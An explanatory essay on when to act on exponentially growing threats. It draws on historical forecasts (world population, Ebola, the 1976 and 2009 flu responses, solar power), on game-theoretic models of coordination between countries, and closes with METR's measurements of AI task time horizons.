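Someone deciding whether to act often doesn't need to know the ceiling or the date of the turning point. In Spain on 29 March, a 74% chance that cases would keep growing was a good reason to tighten the lockdown, even though nobody could say when the peak would come. Castro and colleagues also think this chance seems to justify the stricter measures.

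If growth stays exponential, the official's outbreak reaches the contact tracers' limit of 1,000 cases in just under 27 days. With a ceiling of 20,000 cases, it reaches the limit less than a day later, and with a ceiling of 2,000, about four days later. With a ceiling of 800, it never reaches the limit. So the official needs to know how likely the ceiling is to be above 1,000, but whether it is 2,000 or two million hardly matters. The exact ceiling matters more for other decisions, such as how many vaccine doses to order.

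As a last resort, the official could estimate this chance with Gott's formula. If the outbreak began with one case and has doubled every four days, it took about 13 days to reach ten cases. The chance that it will keep growing for another 27 days is then 13/(13 + 27), or about a third.

The formula is not useful for calculating the expected number of cases. As with the slow surveillance system, the number of cases grows faster than the probability of continued growth falls, so most of the expected number comes from the small chance that nearly everyone gets infected.

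Whether a rough estimate of a third is good enough depends on what the official stands to lose by waiting. In the earlier example, if control would stop working within the week, acting today was better when the chance of growth was above 6%. A third is so far above 6% that the estimate could be badly wrong without changing the decision. If control would only become more expensive as cases rose, the threshold was 30%. A third is too close to 30% for the official to rely on such a crude rule, and they would need to learn more about how the infection spreads.

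## How have past extrapolations gone wrong, and what did acting on them cost?

Some forecasters expect growth to slow much later than it does, and others expect it to slow much earlier. The best-known deadline set by the first group passed in November 2026.

### A population formula that reached infinity

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of the world's population over nearly two thousand years. They assumed that people cooperate, so a larger population is better at overcoming famine and other dangers and grows faster. This leads to *hyperbolic* growth, which is faster than exponential because each doubling takes only about half as long as the one before. Their formula for the population in year t was

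N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

which becomes infinite late in 2026. They chose 13 November as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, and the estimated date had a margin of error of five and a half years, as the population scientist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

The formula typically came within 7% of the historical estimates. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Napoleon could have used it to predict the date to within 30 years. The table compares the formula's predictions with later populations, in billions.

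| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Yearly growth, formula | Yearly growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% | 1.0% |

In 1990, the world's population was slightly higher than the formula predicted, but its growth rate had been falling for about two decades, when the formula required it to keep rising. This may explain why experts disagree about when the formula failed. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it became inaccurate around 1993, which fits the population total. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the departure to within a few years of the formula's publication, which fits the growth rate. The growth rate is the better warning sign.

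World population is hard to forecast, even with data up to 2023. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that population growth was roughly hyperbolic from 1700 to 2000 and then slowed, and predicts a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030. But the population is already about 8.3 billion, according to the United Nations figure that DeGeurin (2026) gives in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower, but the predicted peak still looks too low. The UN expects about 10.3 billion people in the 2080s.

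The 1960 formula failed because people chose to have fewer children. Cohen complains that von Foerster didn't allow for this. The formula didn't, but the paper ended by proposing that people reduce the average family to just over two children, which is close to today's world average. Rocha, who knew him, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation* (2026) that von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to assume that nothing will change, and to persuade people to act. Criticizing the paper as a failed prediction therefore misses its purpose, but the formula is still a good example of how a curve can fit two thousand years of data and fail to predict the next sixty years.

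### Ehrlich's famines

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich said that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Four to five million did, mostly because of war, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*.

Ehrlich and his wife Anne wrote the first draft of *The Population Bomb* in about three weeks from his lecture notes. They reasoned that a species that outgrows its resources crashes, and didn't fit a curve. The population kept growing as they predicted, and has more than doubled since, but they were wrong about food. Farmers adopted better seeds, fertiliser and irrigation, and the share of people who go hungry fell from about one in four to one in ten. A famine forecast depends on the gap between population and food supply, and Ehrlich extrapolated only population.

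He later said that the famines in his book were scenarios, not predictions, and the book does contain that caveat. But in 1970 he told CBS News that "the end" would come within 15 years, meaning that the planet would no longer be able to support humanity.

The wider alarm about population, to which Ehrlich contributed, led many Indian states to require people to be sterilised before they could get water, ration cards or medical care. Doctors in India sterilised more than eight million people in one year in the mid-1970s. Ehrlich supported sterilisation campaigns but not their brutality, according to Smithsonian magazine. Demsas (2026) judges him more harshly in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, noting that he wanted the United States to send helicopters and surgical instruments to help with a coercive campaign.

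This would not have been a good policy even if the forecast had been right. Preventing births would have done little to stop a famine within the decade, because nearly all the people who needed food were already alive. Offering contraception to people who wanted it, though, would have been worthwhile whether or not Ehrlich was right.

### The Ebola projection of 1.4 million cases

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues. It projected that if reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone kept doubling about every 20 days, the two countries would have 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after multiplying by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases.

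The whole epidemic, including Guinea, ended with 28,610 reported cases and 11,308 deaths, according to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*. The fair comparison is with the projection of 550,000, which also leaves out unreported cases. People often use the 1.4 million instead, which includes them. Even the 550,000 was at least 19 times too high.

The model did well over short periods. About two weeks after the last data it used, its projections were 9% too high for Liberia and 8% too low for Sierra Leone. But it projected 8,000 cases by the end of September, and reaching the 550,000 it projected for January would take six more doublings. Meltzer and colleagues suggested that it might be better to project only about three months ahead, and the January figure was nearly five months ahead. They also wrote that the higher projections would become very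 unlikely as help arrived.

The CDC estimated that 1.4 million people would catch Ebola if nobody did anything more. In January 2015 the agency said its new estimates were different because treatment units, home care kits and community education had followed the first estimate (CDC's *Questions and Answers*, 2015).

A *self-defeating warning* is one that leads people to prevent what it describes. If the Ebola projection was one, it turned out wrong because it helped prevent what it projected. The agency's own account, *Ebola in West Africa*, describes the model as key to a faster and larger response by the United States and other countries. That is plausible, but a warning can explain why the harm didn't happen only if growth slowed after the warning, people acted because of it, and their actions were enough to slow the growth.

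The timing doesn't fit well in Liberia. *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak* reports that by 28 September, two days after the CDC published its projection, forecasts assuming no change had been too high there for six weeks. Some of the gap may reflect undercounting, because overstretched health workers can miss more cases as an epidemic grows. But cases in Liberia soon fell, and many of the new treatment centres opened too late to matter. The New York Times reported in April 2015 that the 11 centres the American military built there had treated only 28 Ebola patients. In Sierra Leone, cases kept rising until November, so foreign help had more time to make a difference.

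Many Liberians had probably changed their behaviour already. *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County* describes a model fitted to the county's cases from June and July. Without any change in behaviour, half the simulations produced at least 13,411 reported cases by November, far more than occurred. When the researchers added gradually increasing awareness of the disease, the model fitted the real epidemic very well. This is good evidence that behaviour mattered, but it is weaker than it looks because the researchers added awareness after they knew the outcome.

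*Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* examines a different explanation, that the epidemic slowed because some people were much more exposed to the virus than others. Such an epidemic can run out of highly exposed people to infect while nearly everyone else is still susceptible. To the extent this is right, the epidemic would have slowed even if nobody had issued a warning.

Still, the decision to send help depended only on growth lasting longer than the delay, not on cases reaching 1.4 million. In a scenario that Meltzer and colleagues simulated, new cases peaked at 1,335 a day if treatment units began expanding in late September, and at 4,178 if they began a month later. The January figure mattered more for deciding how many beds to build, and for that purpose it was badly misleading.

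### Trends expected to flatten too soon

Forecasts of solar power were wrong in the opposite direction: they were too low. In 2009 the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected 244 by 2030, as The Economist recounted in June 2024. Capacity passed that level in 2016. The agency's figures imply a doubling about every six years, but capacity actually doubled about every two.

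The agency has long replied that its scenarios show what would follow from particular government policies and are not forecasts. Governments kept adding new policies. This defence is the same as the CDC's, and equally strong. A projection that assumes no further action will be too high when people act to stop a trend and too low when they act to speed it up. In both cases, readers will take it for a forecast unless someone tells them how likely the assumption is to hold.

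Felix Creutzig and colleagues (2017) found in *The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change* that models had consistently underestimated solar power, and attributed its growth to both government support and rapid technological learning. Manufacturers who make more panels learn to make them more cheaply, and cheaper panels sell better. A modeller who underestimates how fast prices fall will expect growth to slow sooner than it does.

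Astral Codex Ten says that solar deployment kept growing at the same rate every year while forecasters expected it to level off. That slightly overstates the case, because growth did slow. The world had around 2,000 gigawatts of solar capacity by the end of 2024, so the doubling time since 2016 has been closer to three years than two. Still, someone who had extended the exponential would have been much closer than the IEA.

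Astral Codex Ten also mocks the United Nations for repeatedly predicting that falling birth rates would level off. In 2019, for example, the UN expected South Korean women to have about 1.1 children each in the early 2020s, but by 2023 the figure was 0.72. UN demographers generally assume that very low birth rates will recover somewhat. That assumption had some basis, since birth rates had recovered in several European countries, but the Korean data didn't show the decline stopping. The Korean rate did rise slightly in 2024, but from a much lower level than the UN had expected.

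In 2017 the UN projected that the world would have 11.2 billion people in 2100, but by 2024 it had lowered its projection to 10.2 billion. A government that relied on the earlier figures may have built too many schools and saved too little for pensions.

The UN has a much better record on total population. In 1958 it projected about 6.3 billion people for the year 2000, within about 3% of the actual figure. Most of the people who will be alive in 20 years have already been born, so a mistake about births takes decades to change the total very much, whereas nothing comparable slows the errors in an epidemic forecast.

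### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In 1976 the US government acted against swine flu before there was a trend to extrapolate, whereas Ehrlich's readers and the CDC's could see one. Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, reconstructed the government's decisions in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). The next administration's health secretary commissioned their review.

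In February 1976 a soldier died at Fort Dix, a New Jersey army base, and laboratories found that he had a flu virus related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. They confirmed 13 cases on the base, and blood tests suggested that about 230 soldiers had been infected. Most Americans under 50 had no antibodies against the virus, but nobody found it spreading outside the base.

Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in eggs, which takes months. To have enough by the autumn, the government had to order it by about the end of March. David Sencer, the director of the CDC, recommended ordering enough for everyone and planning to vaccinate them all. As the proposal moved up through the government, the uncertainty disappeared from it. The health secretary wrote in a note to the budget director that, according to projections, the virus would kill a million Americans that year. On 24 March President Gerald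 Ford announced that the government would try to vaccinate every American, at a cost of $135 million.

This combined two decisions, making the vaccine and giving it to people, when only the first was urgent. At a meeting in March, Russell Alexander, a CDC adviser, had suggested storing the vaccine until the virus reappeared. Others feared that flu would spread faster than health workers could vaccinate people. Their fear was reasonable, because the programme later took about ten weeks to reach a fifth of the population, and an outbreak that doubled every week would grow about 1,000-fold in that time.

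By the summer, there was much more evidence. The southern hemisphere had gone through its winter flu season without swine flu. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine and at first supported the programme, now wanted to stockpile the vaccine. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, so in August Congress made the federal government responsible for claims. The government went ahead, and vaccinations began on 1 October.

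In November doctors began to report cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. The government stopped the programme on 16 December, after vaccinating more than 40 million people against a pandemic that did not occur. *Guillain-Barré syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (Schonberger et al., 1979) counted 1,098 cases nationwide between October and January, 532 of them in recently vaccinated people. Some of these would have occurred anyway. The researchers estimated that the vaccine caused slightly less than one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 in all. About 30 of the vaccinated patients died.

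A rough calculation suggests that the vaccinations were not obviously a mistake. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 100,000 Americans, about as many as the one in 1957, and the vaccinations would have prevented a tenth of those deaths. They would have saved 10,000 lives, compared with about 30 deaths from the vaccine. Counting only deaths, vaccinating was better than doing nothing if the chance of a pandemic was above 0.3%.

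The alternative was to keep the vaccine in storage. If that would have saved half as many people in a pandemic as vaccinating at once, because many would have got their injections too late, vaccinating at once was better only if the chance of a pandemic was above 0.6%. In March an official could easily have believed it was. By October, after eight months without another outbreak, it was a close call, and the money and public trust at stake were reasons to choose storage.

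The government's worst mistake was having no plan to reconsider. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised officials for this and for deciding more in March than they had to. They advised separating the decision to prepare from the decision to deploy, and asking experts at the start what evidence would change their minds. On this view, ordering the vaccine in March would have been reasonable, even though nobody turned out to need it.

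### The flu pandemic of 2009

The 2009 swine flu pandemic was much milder than many had feared. Early calculations at the WHO suggested that it could kill two to seven million people even if its effects were relatively mild, according to Mindplex's *The Big One* (2026). The official toll of about 18,000 counted only laboratory-confirmed deaths, and later estimates were in the hundreds of thousands. If 300,000 people died, the early figures were 7 to 23 times too high, rather than more than 100 times as the official toll suggests.

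The WHO's experts had been thinking of the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, which each killed over a million people. But many older people, who usually make up most flu deaths, turned out to have some immunity to the new virus.

During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, governments bought far more vaccine than people wanted. Drug companies earned $7 billion to $10 billion from the sales, while countries including France and Britain tried to cancel orders and sell their surplus. In the United States, though, most of the vaccine arrived after infections had peaked in October. If the virus had been as deadly as the WHO feared, Americans would have regretted not having the vaccine sooner. This supports the 1976 decision to order vaccine early, though not the decision to inject everyone.

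The false alarm also made people less willing to listen to the next one. In 2009 Richard Schabas, a former chief medical officer of Ontario, called the WHO the "World Hysteria Organization". On 3 March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the American radio host Dennis Prager used the same phrase and cited the 2009 flu as an earlier case of hysteria. Nobody knows how many people this persuaded, but a false alarm does harm beyond the money spent on unused vaccine.

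### Why lists of failed forecasts mislead

People remember failures like these because they are striking. When Ehrlich died in March 2026, obituaries recalled the famines he had predicted, and *False Prophets of Doom* called his book "utterly wrong". Few people write articles about the UN's 1958 projection, which was nearly right. Someone who learns about forecasting from such stories will therefore overestimate how often alarming forecasts fail.

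Collections of trends that lasted longer than people expected have the same problem. Astral Codex Ten chose solar power and birth rates to show that this can happen. They do show it, but one could also find plenty of trends that flattened when people expected.

Even an unbiased list could be misleading, because acting on a warning can be right even when the disaster is unlikely. If experts give 100 warnings of disasters that they correctly consider 10% likely, about 90 of the disasters won't happen, and a critic could cite all of those as false alarms. Readers need to know what probability the experts gave to judge whether the warnings were too alarmist.

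A list of false alarms can include successful warnings, since an outbreak that a government stopped early can look as if it was never dangerous. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) reviewed 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation and found only four genuine false alarms, including the 1976 swine flu. In the others, the danger was real, scientists had not settled the question, or the case didn't belong on the list for some other reason. The 88 cases were not a random sample of alarms, so they don't show how often alarms are false, but they are a good reason to check a list of false alarms before relying on it.

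There doesn't seem to be any systematic count of how often warnings about exponential trends come true. To produce one, researchers would have to collect warnings before knowing the outcomes, and record each forecaster's probability and whether the forecast assumed that nobody would act. The closest evidence comes from research on technology. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) forecast the costs of 62 technologies using only the data available at each past date, then compared the forecasts with later costs. Assuming that costs would keep falling exponentially worked almost as well as the best method, which predicted costs from the total amount produced.

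So extrapolating an exponential can be a sensible method. But these technologies had lasted long enough for someone to record their costs, and falling costs don't use up the people or materials they depend on. The result is weak evidence about whether the official's ten cases will become a thousand. To judge that, the official would need to know what happened after other outbreaks of similar infections reached ten cases, including those that ended so quickly that hardly anyone wrote about them.

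## How does the best timing change when many parties decide?

So far, the official has decided for everyone the outbreak could harm. If the outbreak could spread to a neighbouring country, someone there has to decide too, and both may act at the wrong time even if each reasons well.

Giovanniello and Perroni (2020), in *Climate Change and Pandemics*, trace countries' mistimed action to the option value of waiting. A country waits too long for more information when acting early would also protect others, because it bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. If its action harms others, it acts too soon because it ignores that harm.

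### Protecting a shared resource

In their model, two countries share something worth protecting, such as the climate. They agree on the probability β that a threat to it is real, and they will learn next period whether it is. Each can invest once, at a cost of 1 now or γ later. If the threat is real, an investment is worth v/2 to each country when made now but only δρv/2 when made later, where δ discounts the future and ρ is the share of the investment's effectiveness that survives the delay. Both countries will invest if they learn that the threat is real, so they only have to decide whether to invest before then.

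If both invest now, each expects to gain βv − 1. If both wait, each expects δβ(ρv − γ). These are equal when β is

joint threshold = 1/(δγ + (1 − δρ)v)

Above this probability, both should act now. But a country deciding alone counts only its own half of the benefit from its investment, so v/2 replaces v:

separate threshold = 1/(δγ + (1 − δρ)v/2)

The separate threshold is higher. When the probability lies between the two thresholds, both countries wait, although each would be better off if both acted. The table shows them for invented figures (v = 6, δ = 0.9, γ = 1.1).

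| Effectiveness left after the delay (ρ) | Joint threshold | Separate threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 78% |
| 80% | 37% | 55% |
| 50% | 23% | 38% |

If the harm grows quickly, late action achieves less, so ρ is lower. Both thresholds then fall, but the joint threshold falls proportionally more. Countries deciding separately therefore act on weaker evidence than they would if the harm grew slowly, but they still wait for stronger evidence than they should.

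Giovanniello and Perroni also model an epidemic in which infections in each country depend on the measures in all of them. The more countries there are, the further their measures fall short of what would be best for everyone. In one two-country example, cooperating governments keep tightening their measures until the disease stops spreading, while governments that decide separately give up once they lose hope of a cure, and eventually everyone is infected. This example unrealistically assumes that survivors stay contagious forever, but cooperating countries also act sooner in a version where survivors can stop being contagious.

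### When one country can act for both

Free-riding is easiest to see when one country's action is enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a threat to two countries is real with probability 20%, and that either can stop it for both today at a cost of 10. If neither does, they will learn after three doublings whether the threat is real. If it is, each will by then have suffered an extra harm of 35, as in the earlier two-period example, and they will split the cost of 10. Each country's expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.2 × (5 + 35) = 8.

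| | B acts now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A acts now | A pays 10, B pays 10 | A pays 10, B pays 0 |
| A waits | A pays 0, B pays 10 | A loses 8, B loses 8 |

A and B are each better off waiting whatever the other does, so both wait and together lose 16. If A acted and B paid half the bill, each would lose only 5.

A government responsible for both countries would act now if learning the truth took more than about 2.3 doublings. Separate governments would wait up to about 3.3 doublings, and the harm doubles during that extra time.

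After four doublings, each of two countries would lose 16 if neither acted, so each would rather act alone than let that happen, but would still prefer the other to act. If they decide at the same time and can't coordinate, each acts with probability 3/8 in the symmetric equilibrium, and nobody acts 39% of the time. With ten countries, nobody acts 63% of the time, because each has more neighbours to rely on. Faster growth makes it less likely that two countries both hold back, but increases the loss if they do. With five doublings, the chance that neither acts falls to 10%, but the loss rises to 32 each.

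Countries that can see one another may instead hold out, each preferring that another volunteer first, even though waiting harms them all. Economists call this a *war of attrition* (Morath, 2011). *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) analyses the case where each party privately knows its own cost of acting. In that case, the party that eventually volunteers is the right one, because it has the lowest cost, but it acts late.

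### Waiting to see what others do

Countries may wait for each other even when nobody benefits from anyone else's action. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) studies investors who each have some private information. An investor who acts reveals that information, so everyone would like the others to go first, but nobody learns anything if everyone waits.

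Suppose (again with invented figures) that several hundred health agencies are watching for a threat that has a 50% chance of being real. If it is real, three-quarters of them have seen a warning sign, and if it isn't, a quarter have. An agency that has seen the sign therefore considers the threat 75% likely. Acting costs 0.6 and is worth 1 if the threat is real, so it is worthwhile when the threat is more than 60% likely. Waiting one period reduces the net gain by 10%.

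If the threat is real, an average of only about 1.3 of these hundreds of agencies act in the first period of Chamley and Gale's equilibrium, and there is a 27% chance that none does. When none acts, the agencies lower their estimate that the threat is real to 55%, so none ever acts. Adding more agencies doesn't help, because it only increases the number that wait. Chamley and Gale found that investment in large groups stays low at first, then either surges or collapses.

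Collapse is more likely when agencies can react quickly. If waiting a period reduced the gain by only 1%, the chance that nobody acts against a real threat would rise to about 35%. If waiting halved the gain, every agency that had seen the sign would act immediately. Fast exponential growth can therefore end this kind of delay, though it doesn't end free-riding.

Real outbreaks also produce evidence of their own as cases rise, so agencies that wait for each other are more likely to act late than never to act. They could avoid even that delay by sharing what they have seen. With several hundred reports, they would know almost immediately whether the threat was real.

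### When parties rush

Giovanniello and Perroni don't model actions that harm others, but their formula can cover them. Suppose buying up protective masks early is worth 3 to a country but harms its neighbour by 1, and both the benefit and the harm are 20% smaller if it buys later. With the same discount and costs as before, the country will buy now if the threat is at least 55% likely. If the neighbour's loss is counted too, the country should buy now only if the threat is more than 65% likely.

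Fear of missing a scarce opportunity also makes people rush. In *Real Options and Preemption Under Incomplete Information*, a firm may lose an investment to a rival. Depending on how much it fears this, it may wait as long as a monopolist would, or invest as soon as the project breaks even and give up all the usual value of waiting. *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003) combines this fear of a rival with learning from others. The first firm to invest gains market share and the second learns from the first, so the result is either a race to invest or a war of attrition, in which each firm waits for the other to go first.

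### The unilateralist's curse

Parties can also act too early even when they all want what is best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a step that any one of several parties can take on behalf of all. If each party acts whenever it estimates that the step's value is positive, the party with the highest estimate decides for everyone, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high.

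Let V be the true value of the step, and F(x) the probability that a party's error is below x. A party refrains with probability F(−V), so the probability that at least one of N parties acts is

1 − F(−V)^N

If the step is harmful, with V below zero by one standard deviation of the errors, a single party would take it 16% of the time. With four parties, at least one takes it about half the time, and with twenty, 97% of the time.

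Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to "do little harm". Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

When any of several parties can act alone against a growing threat, the most alarmed one acts first. Suppose several governments could each release genetically altered mosquitoes to stop a disease, and the right time is day 30. If their estimates are typically off by five days, the first of five governments will act about six days early on average, and the first of twenty about nine days early.

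Requiring everyone to agree reverses the problem, because the least worried party can then block the rest. With five governments, the release would come about six days late. If cases double every four days, they nearly triple in that time. A majority vote is better than either rule here, because it follows the middle estimate.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the curse depends on parties naively following their own estimates. A more careful party notices that its choice matters only if nobody else acts, which suggests that the others have seen reasons not to. In one example, 15 parties each have a 75% accurate impression of whether a step is good. If they follow their impressions, somebody takes a harmful step 99% of the time. If they reason carefully, each party with a favourable impression acts only about 15% of the time. By the same formulas, somebody still takes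 a harmful step 43% of the time, and nobody takes a good one 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour their advice to conform, since mavericks started much of what people now consider progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to defend acting alone. This defence works well for publishing unpopular ideas but less well for releasing rabbits into the wild, which nobody could reverse.

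### Which error to expect

| Situation | Likely error | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| One party pays and others benefit | Too late | Sharing the cost |
| Others' moves reveal what they know | Too late | Sharing data |
| Acting first takes something from others | Too early | Sharing supplies |
| Any party can act for all, and estimates differ | Too early | Sharing data, majority vote |
| Every party must agree | Too late | Majority vote |

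The unilateralist's curse rarely applies to lockdowns, because one country can't lock down another. Countries can still free-ride, since a country that controls its outbreak also protects its neighbours. The curse and free-riding can partly cancel out when the party that acts for everyone must also bear the burden of acting, because the most alarmed party then has a selfish reason to hold back.

### Sharing the cost of fire ants

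Australia's federal, state and territory governments have long shared the cost of fighting red imported fire ants, an invasive species that can kill people and damage crops. They agreed to fund an eradication programme after the ants turned up in Brisbane, Queensland, in February 2001, according to Parliament of Australia's *Australia's response to red imported fire ants*. By 2003 the programme had reduced the ants to a very low density. Governments then cut its funding, and the ants rebounded. Ron Glanville, a former chief veterinary officer of Queensland, called the cut a poor decision in hindsight.

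A Senate committee concluded in 2024 that the slow approach and early cuts had contributed significantly to the fire ants' spread. The programme cost about 31 million Australian dollars a year on average for its first 22 years, and the plan for 2023 to 2027 costs 148 million a year. But more money in 2003 might not have eradicated the ants. Ferrier reports in *Fire ants inquiry shines light on decades of failure* that a former member of the programme told the inquiry American experts had thought from the start that eradication wasn't feasible.

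Optimism rather than free-riding may explain the 2003 cut, but there is better evidence that states were reluctant to pay for each other's protection. Helen Scott-Orr, who led a 2021 review of the programme, told the senators that New South Wales had contributed more than any other state. This was hard for New South Wales to justify to its treasury because all the money went to Queensland. At one point, only these two states had publicly committed their shares of the new plan, according to AFDJ's *Fire ants in the spotlight with Federal Senate inquiry viewing funding failures*. The others had followed by April 2024, but Western Australia promised only two years of funding.

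The plan looks cheap for the country as a whole. It costs 593 million dollars, and AFDJ reports government modelling that puts the damage at 2 billion a year if the ants get out of control. Delaying that damage by four months would save more than the plan costs. Queensland's share is only 61 million, so sharing the cost makes it much easier for the state to act.

Australia now has a standing agreement for sharing the cost of responses to environmental pests, which it didn't have in 2001. Agreeing on the shares beforehand helps most when a threat grows quickly. Ten days of delay for negotiation would do great damage in the official's outbreak, but a pest that doubles every year grows by only 2% in that time.

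Shared programmes can still be slow. The Senate committee complained that layers of bureaucracy hindered quick decisions. Ferrier reports that Scott-Orr's review, which called for 200 to 300 million dollars a year, went unpublished for two years, so people outside the programme couldn't use it to press for more money.

In November 2026, authorities found a fire ant colony with several queens in western Sydney. It was the first of its kind in New South Wales and harder to treat than usual. It probably came from overseas, so underfunding in Queensland doesn't explain it. The state's agriculture minister called on the federal government to tighten border controls, according to The Queenslander's *Wider fire ant infestation found as taskforce announced* (2026).

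### Coordinating lockdowns in Europe

European countries could have gained a lot from coordinating their lockdowns in 2020, according to simulations in *Assessing the impact of coordinated COVID-19 exit strategies across Europe* (Ruktanonchai, Floyd and colleagues, 2020). The simulations used mobile phone data to estimate how people moved between regions. If France alone had lifted its restrictions early, a second epidemic would have reached the whole continent about five weeks sooner.

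They also simulated countries that alternated three weeks of lockdown with three weeks without. After four such cycles, the virus had stopped spreading within Europe in 90% of simulations if all countries locked down at the same time, but in only 5% if half locked down while the other half were open. Each country spent the same number of weeks in lockdown either way. These simulations leave out infections arriving from other continents, so Europe would have needed good testing and tracing to keep the virus out afterwards.

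Alemanno (2020), in *The European Response to COVID-19*, describes how European Union members mostly acted separately, even though the EU already had a legal framework for cross-border health threats. *European countries policy responses against SARS-Cov-2 in the context of vaccinations* finds that they still weren't coordinating their measures by the end of 2021.

Delay can itself make cooperation harder. *From Diversity to Coordination* argues that delay weakened countries' incentive to cooperate in 2020, because they had different interests at different times. A country whose outbreak started two weeks before its neighbour's may want a lockdown immediately, while the neighbour still hopes to avoid one.

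## Does the argument carry over to AI progress?

Some people think the world is repeating with artificial intelligence the mistake governments made when they reacted late to Covid-19. In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published a blog post called *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He compared talk of an AI bubble with the first weeks of the pandemic, when politicians and journalists kept treating a global outbreak as a remote possibility long after the trend had made it obvious. He argued that people see AI make mistakes when it writes programs and conclude that it will never do the work as well as humans, although a few years earlier AI that could program at all was science fiction. He extended the trend in AI's abilities and predicted that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026.

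Schrittwieser argued only about what would happen. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, had already drawn a policy lesson in 2020, in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. If AI advances gradually, people have time to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem. Krakovna argued that Covid-19 had given institutions the same chances and most hadn't used them, so gradual progress in AI wouldn't go well by default either.

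Schrittwieser's argument depends on a measured trend, but Krakovna's only requires that institutions respond slowly to a visible problem, so it works even if AI progress isn't exponential.

### METR's time horizon

Much of the evidence for that trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the *50% time horizon*. This is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate.

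METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then has each AI model try the same tasks several times, and fits a curve to the probability p that the model succeeds at a task that takes a human t minutes:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t

Here α is higher for more capable models, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time task length doubles. Success and failure are equally likely when the right-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

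A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. Its chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so an experienced employee would often need less time.

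From 2019 to early 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) now estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

Schrittwieser's prediction came true a few months early, at least on METR's central estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered this much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the January guess, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

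The choice of tasks affects the measured speed of AI progress. When METR (2026) introduced a larger task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans seem to matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis handles these errors, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but with a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would move the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by only about four months.

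### An S-curve through the same data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that METR's data could equally support a plateau. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading AI models, the last released in November 2025, and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. If they were right, growth had already begun to slow while others were still extrapolating an exponential.

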